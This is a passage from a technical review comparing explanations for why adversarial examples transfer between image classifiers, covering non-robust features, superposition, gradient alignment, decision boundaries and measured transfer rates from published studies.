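Li and colleagues used a construction that Ilyas and colleagues had also introduced, which changes an unrelated image until a trained network's last-layer activations match those for a labelled image. If the network was trained in the ordinary way, the result still looks like the unrelated image, and its label depends on non-robust features. If the network was adversarially trained, the changes are visible and the label depends on robust features. Li and colleagues trained an encoder on each kind of dataset and fitted a linear classifier to its output. They then divided the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary images.

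On CIFAR-10, this ratio for contrastive learning was 0.79 with robust features and 0.43 with non-robust ones. The lowest ratio across supervised learning and the three self-supervised methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, supervised learning reached 0.65 with non-robust features, but the diffusion model reached only 0.14. With robust features, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.88 and 0.86.

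Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning and are not really useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training data to control a model's answers. The comparison is misleading because non-robust features help a model classify clean photographs, and a planted pattern does not. The way the non-robust dataset is built also makes the test hard for self-supervised methods. The visible content of each image is unrelated to its label, so only a faint pattern connects the image to the label. Training without labels does little to preserve that pattern, and contrastive learning may actively discard it, since cropping or recolouring an image could easily destroy it.

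The definition of a useful feature refers only to inputs and labels, so in that sense useful features belong to the data. Which of them a model uses depends on how it learns. Whether both models use a feature matters more for transfer, because changing a feature will not fool a model that doesn't use it, even if the model could have.

Li and colleagues tested this prediction too. They built adversarial examples against each kind of encoder and its linear classifier, then tried them on the others. The examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) but poorly between learning methods, even between the supervised and contrastive models, which both used a ResNet-50. The study measured transfer by the target models' accuracy, so differences in how fragile the targets were may explain part of the pattern. Still,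 the ResNet-50 comparison suggests that a shared architecture and shared images do not ensure transfer when the objectives differ.

The same experiments weaken the claim that vulnerability comes entirely from the data. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on the robust version of CIFAR-10 gave 48% accuracy under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4% after training on ordinary images. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and networks trained on robust versions of the data kept little of their accuracy. The self-supervised encoders were especially weak. Removing the non-robust features, at least by this method, therefore does not remove the vulnerability.

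### More features than dimensions

The other account places the cause inside the network. Researchers who study what networks represent often treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If the layer has $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other. A network can represent more than $d$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For instance, the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has to distinguish 1,000 classes using only 512 dimensions.

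Overlap causes interference. Suppose feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that the layer's activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer that measures feature $j$ along its own direction gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. On natural inputs, this interference usually stays small because few features are active at once. An attacker can adjust many features slightly so that their contributions all add up in the same direction.

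*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true label can be calculated after any perturbation. Each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, then computes one score per class, $z = W_d h$. When $m$ is smaller than the number of classes, the network has to use superposition.

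The best attack follows in a few lines. Let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the directions along which the network measures the source class and the target class. A perturbation $\delta$ of the input changes the activations by $W_e\delta$, so the target's lead over the source changes by

$$\Delta(z_t - z_s) = (w_t - w_s)^\top W_e\, \delta$$

This is a dot product between $\delta$ and the fixed vector $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$. For a given L2 budget, it is largest when $\delta$ points along that vector:

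$$\delta^{*} = \epsilon\, \frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s) \rVert_2}$$

If input $i$ enters the compressed layer along the direction $v_i$, the attack changes it in proportion to $v_i^\top(w_t - w_s)$, where $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions of the source and target classes. In the trained networks, $v_i$ was close to the direction of that input's class. When all class directions are perpendicular, this product is zero for inputs from every class except the source and the target. When class directions overlap, the attack also changes inputs that have no bearing on which of those two classes is correct.

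Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that represent three classes in two dimensions. In both models, classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Class 3 has the direction (1, 1) in model A, midway between the other two, and (1, −1) in model B, both scaled to length 1. To turn class 1 into class 2, the best attack on model A changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. The best attack on model B uses −1, 1 and −1.41, so it changes the input for class 3 the most. In model B, class 3 overlaps with class 1 and opposes class 2, so lowering its input makes class 2 look more likely.

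The cosine between these two attacks is 0.71. With an L2 budget of 1, a direct attack on model B increases class 2's lead by 2, and the attack built for model A increases it by 1.41. The gradient-alignment formula applies here because the network is linear, which makes $W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$ exactly the gradient of the target's lead with respect to the input. Superposition could therefore be a cause of gradient alignment rather than a rival explanation of transfer.

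In the synthetic task, more superposition made models more fragile. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. In a separate test with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the model's answer also changed the true label.

### Why similar overlaps make attacks transfer

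Two networks can arrange their features identically and still have completely different weights, because one arrangement may be a rotated copy of the other. Let $Q$ be a rotation, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, and suppose the second network has $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for every class $c$. Its best attack points along

$$(QW_e)^\top (Qw_t - Qw_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

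which is the same direction as before. Only the lengths of the class directions and the angles between them matter. By the same algebra, though, the two networks also give identical scores to every input. They are one function written with two sets of weights, and any attack on one must work on the other. The substantive question is whether separately trained networks come close to this condition.

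Stevinson and colleagues found that the data determines whether separately trained models arrange their features the same way. Features that are often active together interfere most often, so training pushes their directions closer to perpendicular. If the inputs for different classes are independent, many arrangements work equally well, and different random starts lead to different ones. Correlations between the inputs rule out most of these arrangements.

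They trained networks on inputs with three kinds of correlation. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each input had a partner that became active at the same time. In the third, the classes formed a circle, with neighbouring classes often active together. For each kind, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds. To measure how similar two networks were, they computed the cosine between every two classes in each network, then correlated the two lists of cosines.

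| Correlation between inputs | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity scores followed the same order with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, at 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

This is a stronger demonstration than a comparison of existing models, because the experimenters controlled the data and kept the architecture and labelling rule the same. It also adds to the case against inevitable transfer. The linear and quadratic models in the XOR experiment differed in what they could represent. These networks had the same design, yet with independent inputs they were vulnerable in largely different ways.

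However, the experiment does not separate superposition from non-robust features as cleanly as it seems to. The correlations that fix the arrangement also make one class's inputs informative about another class. In the circular data, activity in one class makes a neighbouring class more likely to have the largest sum. A third class's inputs can therefore help predict whether class 1 or class 2 is correct, and a network could use them as a non-robust feature. Attacks transferred most in these data. They almost never transferred when the inputs were independent, in which case the third class's inputs contain no such information.

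### What the image classifiers showed

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in vision transformers trained on image datasets. They inserted a narrow layer before the final classification step to vary the amount of superposition there. For each successful attack, they used the input gradients to calculate how much the perturbation pushed each class's score. They compared these pushes with the ones predicted from the overlaps between class directions, $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$, leaving out the source and target classes, which would have inflated the agreement.

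On CIFAR-10, the correlation between actual and predicted pushes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps.

The overlaps were also consistent between random seeds. For CIFAR-10, the correlation between different networks' overlaps was 0.99 with two dimensions and 0.80 with ten. Stevinson and colleagues say this is because classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, end up with nearby directions. The consistency disappeared when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet images. That model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, so it rarely confused classes in ways that could shape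 the arrangement, and the order of the classes varied at random between runs.

These results show how the attacks are structured and that the overlaps are consistent, but the image experiments include no transfer rates. The evidence that shared overlaps make examples transfer therefore comes only from the synthetic networks. The pretrained transformers could be used to test this link, since the account predicts less transfer between networks whose class directions are in different orders. But those networks would share most of their starting weights, which might make examples transfer anyway.

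Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. In their synthetic task, removing superposition removed the adversarial examples. In their transformers, reducing it in the last layer left the models about as fragile as before. On CIFAR-10, going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so a slightly smaller share of the correct answers survived the attack in the wider network. Perhaps superposition in earlier layers keeps the models vulnerable, or perhaps the main cause is something else.

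A network without an inserted layer can also behave as if it had one. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation between the actual pushes and those predicted from the last layer's overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Changing robustness to see whether superposition follows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition affects robustness and whether robustness affects superposition. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were sparser, so that fewer were active at once, the networks packed in more of them, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that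 the arrangement matters as well as the amount of overlap. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one.

For a real network, ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the non-robust-feature account suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network stop using brittle features, the network has fewer features to represent, and its activations should be easier to reconstruct. Superposition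 would then fall because the features changed, and it need not have caused the original vulnerability.

They also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet-18. Clean images activated 126 on average, images from a one-step attack 128, and images from an iterative attack 351. The iterative result fits the idea that strong attacks work by disturbing many features at once, though the one-step result shows an attack need not do so. None of these experiments measured transfer.

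### What a transferring perturbation has to contain

The two accounts give different reasons why two separate networks classify the same perturbed image of a dog as a frog. If the cause is a shared non-robust feature, the perturbation contains a pattern that is more common in pictures of frogs, so another model can learn about frogs from it. Under the superposition account, the perturbation can consist mainly of small changes to features unrelated to frogs. It transfers if those features overlap with the frog direction in the same way in both networks.

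In the synthetic task, the uninformative part could account for two-thirds of the attack's squared length. Suppose 90 class directions are spread evenly over 30 dimensions, and the source and target directions are perpendicular. Before scaling to the budget, the best attack then has three times the squared length it would have without overlap. Only a third of that squared length falls on the inputs for the source and target classes, and the rest falls on inputs for the other 88 classes. If those 88 inputs are independent of which of the two classes is correct, that part of the perturbation works only through interference.

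The remaining third also shows why the relabelling experiment does not rule out superposition. The attack raises the target class's own inputs, and a new network could learn from that part of the perturbation. Gorton and Lewis similarly propose that perturbations combine interfering pieces of circuits that are useful on clean images. This is plausible, but it makes the accounts harder to tell apart, because both then predict that a new network can learn from perturbed images.

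The two accounts also disagree about what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the data and the perturbation budget. For Stevinson and colleagues, it also depends on the network, since the same feature can be robust in a network where its direction is perpendicular to those that matter for the decision and brittle in one where it overlaps with them. Two networks could therefore use the same features and still fail on different perturbations. That is roughly what happened with independent inputs, where the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data and only 5% of attacks transferred.

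## Where the accounts predict different things

All five accounts imply that adversarial examples will often transfer, so a high transfer rate supports all of them. They differ on what should make transfer more or less common, and on how alike two models' mistakes should be. The table compares their predictions for six measurements, assuming that the targets are equally easy to fool and the perturbations equally large.

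"Stated" marks a claim that an account's proponents have made, sometimes after seeing the result. "Inferred" marks a consequence of the account that its proponents do not draw. "Silent" means the account fits either result.

| Measurement | Linearity | Boundaries | Gradients | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often examples transfer | Stated: often, if both models resemble the same linear classifier | Stated: often, if the example goes past the surrogate's boundary by more than the gap to the target's | Stated: more often with better alignment and a larger target gradient | Stated: more often if the models use the same features in the same way | Stated: more often if the models arrange their features similarly |
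| Whether two models make the same wrong choice | Stated: usually, but less often for non-linear models | Silent | Inferred: only if the gradients for that wrong class also align | Stated: usually, unless the models weight two classes' features differently | Inferred: usually, if the arrangements are similar |
| How many orthogonal directions they share | Inferred: many | Inferred: most of the surrogate's | Inferred: more with better alignment | Stated: some, but no number follows | Silent |
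| Effect of a slightly robust surrogate | Silent | Inferred: better transfer if the attack stops at the surrogate's boundary | Stated: better transfer, then worse as robustness grows | Inferred from the original version: worse. Stated in a revised version: better, then worse | Silent |
| Effect of more different architectures | Inferred: little, unless the models become less linear | Silent | Silent | Stated: less transfer to architectures that learn the features less well | Inferred: little, if the data fix the arrangement |
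| Whether examples that fool only one model are common | Inferred: rare from ordinary attacks | Inferred: common only just past the surrogate's boundary | Inferred: common when alignment is poor | Stated: they can exist, but a new model should learn nothing useful from them | Stated: common when the arrangements differ |

### Which wrong class

Goodfellow and colleagues expected models that resemble the same linear classifier to agree on which wrong class they assign to an adversarial example, and strongly non-linear models to agree less. Models whose boundaries around the correct class are close together need not agree on which classes lie beyond those boundaries.

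The derivation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* covers only two classes, so two models that misclassify the same input must choose the same wrong class. With more classes, the models should agree on a wrong class only if their gradients for that class align, and these can be misaligned even when the gradients for the correct class align well.

On the account of Ilyas and colleagues, models that share non-robust features should make the same mistake. But two fooled models sometimes disagree. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues proposed that this happens because a perturbation can contain patterns from two classes, which the models weight differently. Suppose a perturbation adds 2 units of dog patterns and 2 units of frog patterns to a picture of a cat. A model with a weight of 1 for dog patterns and 0.5 for frog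 patterns gives them scores of 2 and 1, and classifies the picture as a dog. A model with the opposite weights classifies it as a frog. Tripling the perturbation triples every score, so the models still disagree. On this account, a larger perturbation won't necessarily make them choose the same class.

Because classes that look alike can also produce agreement, a targeted attack on randomly chosen classes is a better test.

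### How many directions

Suppose a model's loss must rise by $\gamma$ before its answer changes. If the loss is a flat slope with gradient $g$, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ achieves this when the cosine of its angle with $g$ is at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2}$$

Tramèr and colleagues, who print this ratio upside down, proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually orthogonal perturbations can meet the condition, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, each perturbation uses up 0.04 of that total, so at most 25 can fit.

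The same argument gives a limit for two models. Suppose both need a cosine of at least $\alpha$, and their gradient alignment is $R$. The sum of their gradients, each scaled to length 1, has length $\sqrt{2+2R}$, and its component along each shared direction must be at least $2\alpha$. The number of shared directions is therefore at most

$$\frac{2+2R}{4\alpha^2} = \frac{1+R}{2\alpha^2}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this allows 25 shared directions when the gradients point the same way, 18 when $R$ is 0.5 and 12 when they are perpendicular. An attacker needs to know both models to find that many. If the attacker picks 25 directions that each have a cosine of 0.2 with the surrogate's gradient, their average cosine with the target's gradient is $0.2R$. When $R$ is 0.5, this average is 0.1, half of what is needed to fool the target, so a typical direction will not transfer.

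Ilyas and colleagues suggest that shared directions correspond to non-robust features that the models use similarly. But we can't infer the number of features from the number of directions, because a single gradient already allows 25 orthogonal perturbations in this example. A large shared subspace is therefore compatible with one shared feature or many.

### Slightly robust surrogates

A slightly robust model is one trained adversarially with a much smaller perturbation budget than is usual for defence. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop a model from relying on non-robust features. On this account, attacks crafted on a slightly robust surrogate should change fewer of the features that ordinary targets use, and so should transfer less well.

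Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, revised this account after finding that making the surrogate slightly robust helps attacks transfer. They proposed that slightly robust models rely on features that overlap with those of every ordinary model, while the features of two ordinary models may overlap much less. A surrogate that is too robust ignores many of the features its targets use.

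Suppose an ordinary surrogate and an ordinary target each rely equally on four features, two of which they share. With an L2 budget of 1, the attack changes each of the surrogate's features by 0.5, and the target's score falls by 1. If a slightly robust surrogate uses only the two shared features, the attack changes each by 0.71, and the target's score falls by 1.41. If a more robust surrogate uses only one of them, the target's score again falls by 1. This example assumes that training removes the unshared features first, but the revised account gives no strong reason why it should.

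Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same pattern by a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, meaning that its gradient changes direction more slowly as the image changes. It also makes the surrogate's gradients less aligned with those of ordinary targets, an effect they attribute to training on images off the manifold of natural images. Transfer improves as long as the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment. The trade-off alone does not determine where transfer should peak, or whether it must peak at all, so testing the explanation requires measuring smoothness and alignment separately.

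The two explanations predict different changes in alignment with an ordinary target. In the four-feature example, alignment rises from 0.5 to 0.71 as transfer improves, whereas Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires alignment to fall.

The boundary account implies that a slightly robust surrogate helps attacks that stop just past its boundary. Slight robustness moves that boundary outwards, so these attacks move the input farther and cross more of the nearer boundaries of ordinary models. An attack that always uses its full budget gains nothing from this. Under the linearity account, transfer could improve or worsen, since adversarial training might straighten the surrogate's loss but also make the surrogate less like the linear classifier that ordinary networks resemble. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on feature arrangements to future work.

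### Architecture and width

Ilyas and colleagues expect less transfer to architectures that are worse at learning the surrogate's non-robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) add in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because one can blame any failure to transfer on a feature the target could not learn. The relabelling experiment provides a separate check on what an architecture can learn.

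Under the superposition account, layer width may matter more than overall architecture. If correlations in the data determine how features overlap, different architectures that compress the same features into the same number of dimensions should arrange them similarly, while narrow and wide versions of one network may have to arrange them differently. The account therefore suggests less transfer between the narrow and wide versions, even if both learn the same features. The non-robust-feature account gives no reason to expect a drop in that case.

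### Examples that fool only one model

It is easy to build an example that does not transfer if one knows both models. The attacker removes from the surrogate's gradient the part that points along the target's gradient, and moves the image along what remains. On a flat slope this leaves the target's loss unchanged. To have the same effect on the surrogate, the perturbation must be longer than an ordinary one by a factor of

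$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

Under a linear approximation, the shortest perturbation that fools one model without changing the other's output is longer than the shortest that fools the first model regardless of the other. It is only 5% longer when the alignment between the two models' gradients is 0.3, and 2.3 times as long when it is 0.9. Even models that share most of their vulnerability can therefore have adversarial examples that fool only one of them. Such examples refute the claim that adversarial examples always transfer, but none of the five accounts requires that claim. The rate at which ordinary attacks produce them is more informative.

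*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) argues that some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one classifier and others exploit features of the data, and Engstrom and colleagues agree. Both expect that examples of the first kind will not transfer to other models, and that a new network trained on them will not learn to classify clean images.

### The condition for transfer and its causes

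The boundary and gradient accounts describe what must be true of two models for one example to fool both. The other three accounts explain why separately trained models meet that condition.

The two descriptions of the condition largely coincide when the models are close to linear. Suppose each model's boundary is at a distance $D$ from the image along that model's own gradient. Along the surrogate's gradient, the target's boundary is then at a distance of $D/R$, and the gap between the boundaries is

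$$D\left(\frac{1}{R} - 1\right)$$

The gap is a quarter of $D$ when alignment is 0.8 and equals $D$ when alignment is 0.5. The descriptions may not match when the loss is curved, as in the ImageNet maps, where networks with nearly perpendicular gradients had similar boundaries around one photograph.

An account of the condition for transfer is compatible with an account of what causes that condition. For instance, Tramèr and colleagues found that models' adversarial subspaces overlap, and Ilyas and colleagues offer shared features as a reason for the overlap. Causes can also work together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that linearity lets gradient attacks succeed, while superposition determines which directions are sensitive.

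Two accounts are rivals when they give incompatible explanations of the same fact, as Tanay and Griffin's overfitting explanation and the non-robust-feature account do. The feature and superposition accounts are partial rivals, because they differ on what makes a feature fragile.

Shared linear weights, shared features and similar overlaps between features could all align two models' gradients, so evidence that alignment improves transfer doesn't show what causes the alignment. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one possible cause and see whether alignment changes too, for example by removing a predictive pattern from the data, widening a layer or replacing nearly linear units with curved ones. If the change affects transfer even when alignment stays the same along the attack's whole path, the cause must also work in some other way, such as by changing the size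 of the target's gradient.

### What would count against each account

Nakkiran objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty, because every dataset has such features. For any robust feature, one can define another that equals it on every natural image but has the opposite sign a tiny step away. The new feature predicts the label equally well, and a small perturbation reverses it. One could therefore describe almost any adversarial example as reversing a non-robust feature.

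The objection works against the definition but not the relabelling experiment. Engstrom and colleagues say, in reply to a similar point from Gabriel Goh, that their experiments are stricter than their theory. Perturbations that reversed only the artificial part of such a feature would not teach a new network to classify clean images correctly. A test of the account should therefore depend on what a new network can learn.

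With equally fragile targets and equally large perturbations, these results would count against the accounts:

- Linearity would lose support if examples transferred as often, and to the same wrong classes, between strongly non-linear models as between nearly linear ones.
- The boundary account would be in trouble if models with closer boundaries, measured in directions that no attack had chosen, shared no more adversarial examples than models with boundaries farther apart.
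- It would count against the gradient account if making two models' gradients more alike along the attack's whole path did not improve transfer.
- The non-robust-feature account would fail as a general explanation of transfer if perturbations that fooled many models taught a new network nothing about clean images.
- Superposition would look unimportant for transfer if image classifiers with matching feature overlaps shared no more adversarial examples than classifiers whose overlaps differed.

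## Measured transfer rates, shared mistakes and architecture

### The first matrices

Researchers usually report transfer as a matrix, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow built an early one in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), using logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. Waseda and colleagues recount that untargeted examples transferred even between neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees. Papernot's group also trained substitute models on labels obtained by querying a hidden model, and used the substitutes to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

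As with the random forests on MNIST, a high transfer rate to a decision tree is weak evidence for or against any of the explanations unless we also know how easily other perturbations fool the tree.

Liu and colleagues measured transfer on ImageNet the same year. They used 100 photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, and an iterative attack that fooled the surrogate every time. Their error rates are therefore also transfer rates in the strict sense. The lowest was 61%, from GoogLeNet to ResNet-152, and the highest was 95%, from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet. The perturbations were about as large as those in their one-step attack.

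Targeted examples, by contrast, rarely transferred. With perturbations of the same size, the surrogate assigned every image to the chosen class, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images. Enlarging the perturbations didn't improve transfer.

This gap is hard to explain under the linearity account. If two networks closely resembled the same linear classifier, pushing an image towards "window screen" in one should push it towards "window screen" in the other. The gap is also hard to explain under a simple version of the non-robust-feature account, in which the perturbation should contain patterns of the chosen class that other networks recognise. It is easier to explain under the boundary account, which requires only that the networks share the edge of the correct region.

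Liu and colleagues then attacked four of the five networks at once and tested the resulting images on the fifth. The fifth network assigned the attacker's chosen class to 11% of images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% when it was a ResNet. Untargeted examples built this way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time, with smaller perturbations than before.

The gradient-alignment account can explain some of this improvement. Suppose every pair of models has alignment $c$, and the attacker adds up the gradients of $k$ surrogates, each scaled to length 1. The alignment of the sum with a new model's gradient is

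$$\frac{kc}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)c}}$$

With four surrogates and a $c$ of 0.02, the alignment is 0.039, almost twice that of a single surrogate, because the parts peculiar to each network partly cancel while the shared part adds up. However, one-step targeted attacks on the four networks did no better than those on a single network. Liu and colleagues think this is because so few classes occur along a single line, as seen in their maps.

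They also sent targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier, without knowing its training data or list of labels. By their judgement, 76% of the examples built against four networks got labels unrelated to the true one, compared with 57% of those built against VGG-16 alone. Labels close to the target class appeared for 18% and 2%, respectively.

### What current attacks achieve

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives a more recent range. They build adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style images against a ResNet-50, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, and test them on other convolutional networks and vision transformers. The table shows each target model's plain error rate under four untargeted attacks.

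| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Plain iterative | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Iterative with momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Highest average success | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

ViT and Swin are transformers. With momentum, each step partly continues in the direction of earlier steps. The attack in the last row computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations.

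The success rate against ViT rises from 7.5% to 90.6% although the two networks and the budget stay the same. A low rate from a plain attack is therefore weak evidence that two models share few weaknesses, because the surrogate's own gradient may be a poor guide to the weaknesses they do share. The gradient-alignment account predicts this rise, since averaging over many versions of an image removes much of what is specific to the surrogate. The non-robust-feature account also fits if the patterns that survive random transformations are the ones that most networks learn.

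The benchmark also includes an adversarially trained target, against which the first three attacks scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. Because the rates barely differ between such different attacks, they probably reflect images the network gets wrong without any attack.

Targeted transfer from a single surrogate is no longer rare. One attack that learns which transformations to apply at each step made VGG-16 output the chosen class on 80.5% of images and ViT on 41.5%. It used up to 300 steps, compared with ten for the untargeted attacks. So the 0% to 4% rates that Liu and colleagues measured were partly due to the limits of their attack, and the objection to the linearity and feature accounts is weaker than it looked in 2016. Untargeted success still doesn't guarantee targeted success. When the attack in the last row of the table was adapted to target a class, VGG-16 output that class only 19.7%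 of the time.

Adding convolutional surrogates also improves transfer to transformers. When Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional networks together, success rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Targeted and untargeted rates come from different attacks, so comparing them is an indirect way to ask whether two models make the same error. Waseda and colleagues measured this directly. They applied the strict definition of the transfer rate and sorted the examples that fooled the surrogate by the target model's answer:

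- unfooled, if the target model still gave the correct class
- a same mistake, if it gave the surrogate's wrong class
- a different mistake, if it gave some other wrong class

The second and third groups together make up the untargeted transfer rate.

They used CIFAR-10, STL-10 (higher-resolution photographs in ten classes) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). On the two photograph datasets, the networks were VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They trained each architecture three times, twice from the same starting weights and once from different ones, and also used earlier snapshots of the surrogate as targets. The targets therefore ranged from near-copies of the surrogate to quite different networks. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they measured how similar a target was to the surrogate by the distance between the two models' boundaries along the surrogate's gradient.

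Most of the adversarial examples that transferred caused both models to make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes became more common as the models became more similar, and the same-mistake rate had a correlation below −0.90 with the boundary gap in every setting. Its correlation with the overall transfer rate was above 0.99.

Both correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The boundary gap is measured along the direction of the attack, so it nearly repeats the transfer experiment. The transfer rate is the sum of the rates of same mistakes and different mistakes, so if different mistakes stay near 10% while same mistakes go from 30% to 50% to 70%, the transfer rate will correlate almost perfectly with the rate of same mistakes.

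More surprisingly, even near-copies made different mistakes. On STL-10, about 20% of examples from a one-step targeted attack caused different mistakes in networks with the same architecture and starting weights. A network and an earlier snapshot of it also made different mistakes. As the budget grew, same mistakes became more common, but different mistakes stayed about as common or increased.

Waseda and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images towards randomly chosen classes, using a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a VGG-16 as the target. Of the 4,586 examples that fooled the ResNet, 426 caused the same mistake in the VGG and 250 caused a different one. The VGG's wrong answers therefore matched the ResNet's 63% of the time, compared with about 11% if they had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Because the classes were chosen at random, resemblance between classes such as cats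 and dogs cannot explain much of this. The result supports the linearity and feature accounts of which wrong class a transferred example produces, and extends the 2014 test on MNIST to convolutional networks.

### A perturbation with two classes in it

To test their proposal that different mistakes come from perturbations with patterns of two classes, Waseda and colleagues built examples that pushed one model towards one random class and a second model towards another, by minimising the sum of the two losses:

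$$\min_{x'} \; J_1(x', y_1) + J_2(x', y_2) \quad \text{within the budget}$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two models' losses, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two chosen classes. This worked on both models at once for over 90% of images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and for 60% on Fashion-MNIST.

They then ran the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues twice on the same perturbed images, once with the first model's class as the label and once with the second's. If the perturbations contain real patterns of both classes, new networks should learn to classify clean images from either set of labels. The new networks mostly did. With examples built against two ResNet-18s that had the same starting weights, clean accuracy was 50% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and 63% to 83% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 10% for guessing.

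Waseda and colleagues built adversarial examples against a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, then trained new models on them. With the labels aimed at the VGG, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% accuracy, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count 10.2% as above chance, but it is no better than guessing. This does not fit the other results, and that training run may have failed. If it didn't, the ResNet could not learn the patterns that worked on the VGG, which would support the claim that some non-robust features suit only certain architectures.

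The experiment shows that a small perturbation can contain useful patterns from two classes. It doesn't show that this is why ordinary attacks cause different mistakes, because the attack was designed to insert both patterns. A closer test would take ordinary adversarial examples that one network classifies as a dog and another as a frog, train a new network on them using the second network's labels, and check whether it learns anything about clean images. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms also contribute.

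The gradient-alignment account can explain the effect of the budget without referring to features. Suppose the correct class starts 1.5 points ahead of both "dog" and "frog" in two models. For each unit of perturbation, "dog" gains 3 points on the correct class in the surrogate and "frog" gains 1, while in the target "dog" gains 1 and "frog" gains 2. At a length of 0.6, the surrogate predicts "dog" and the target is still correct. At a length of 1, the target predicts "frog", and the lead of "frog" over "dog" in the target keeps growing with length. A larger budget can therefore make the target misclassify some examples differently from the surrogate, and in this example no budget makes both models predict the same wrong class.

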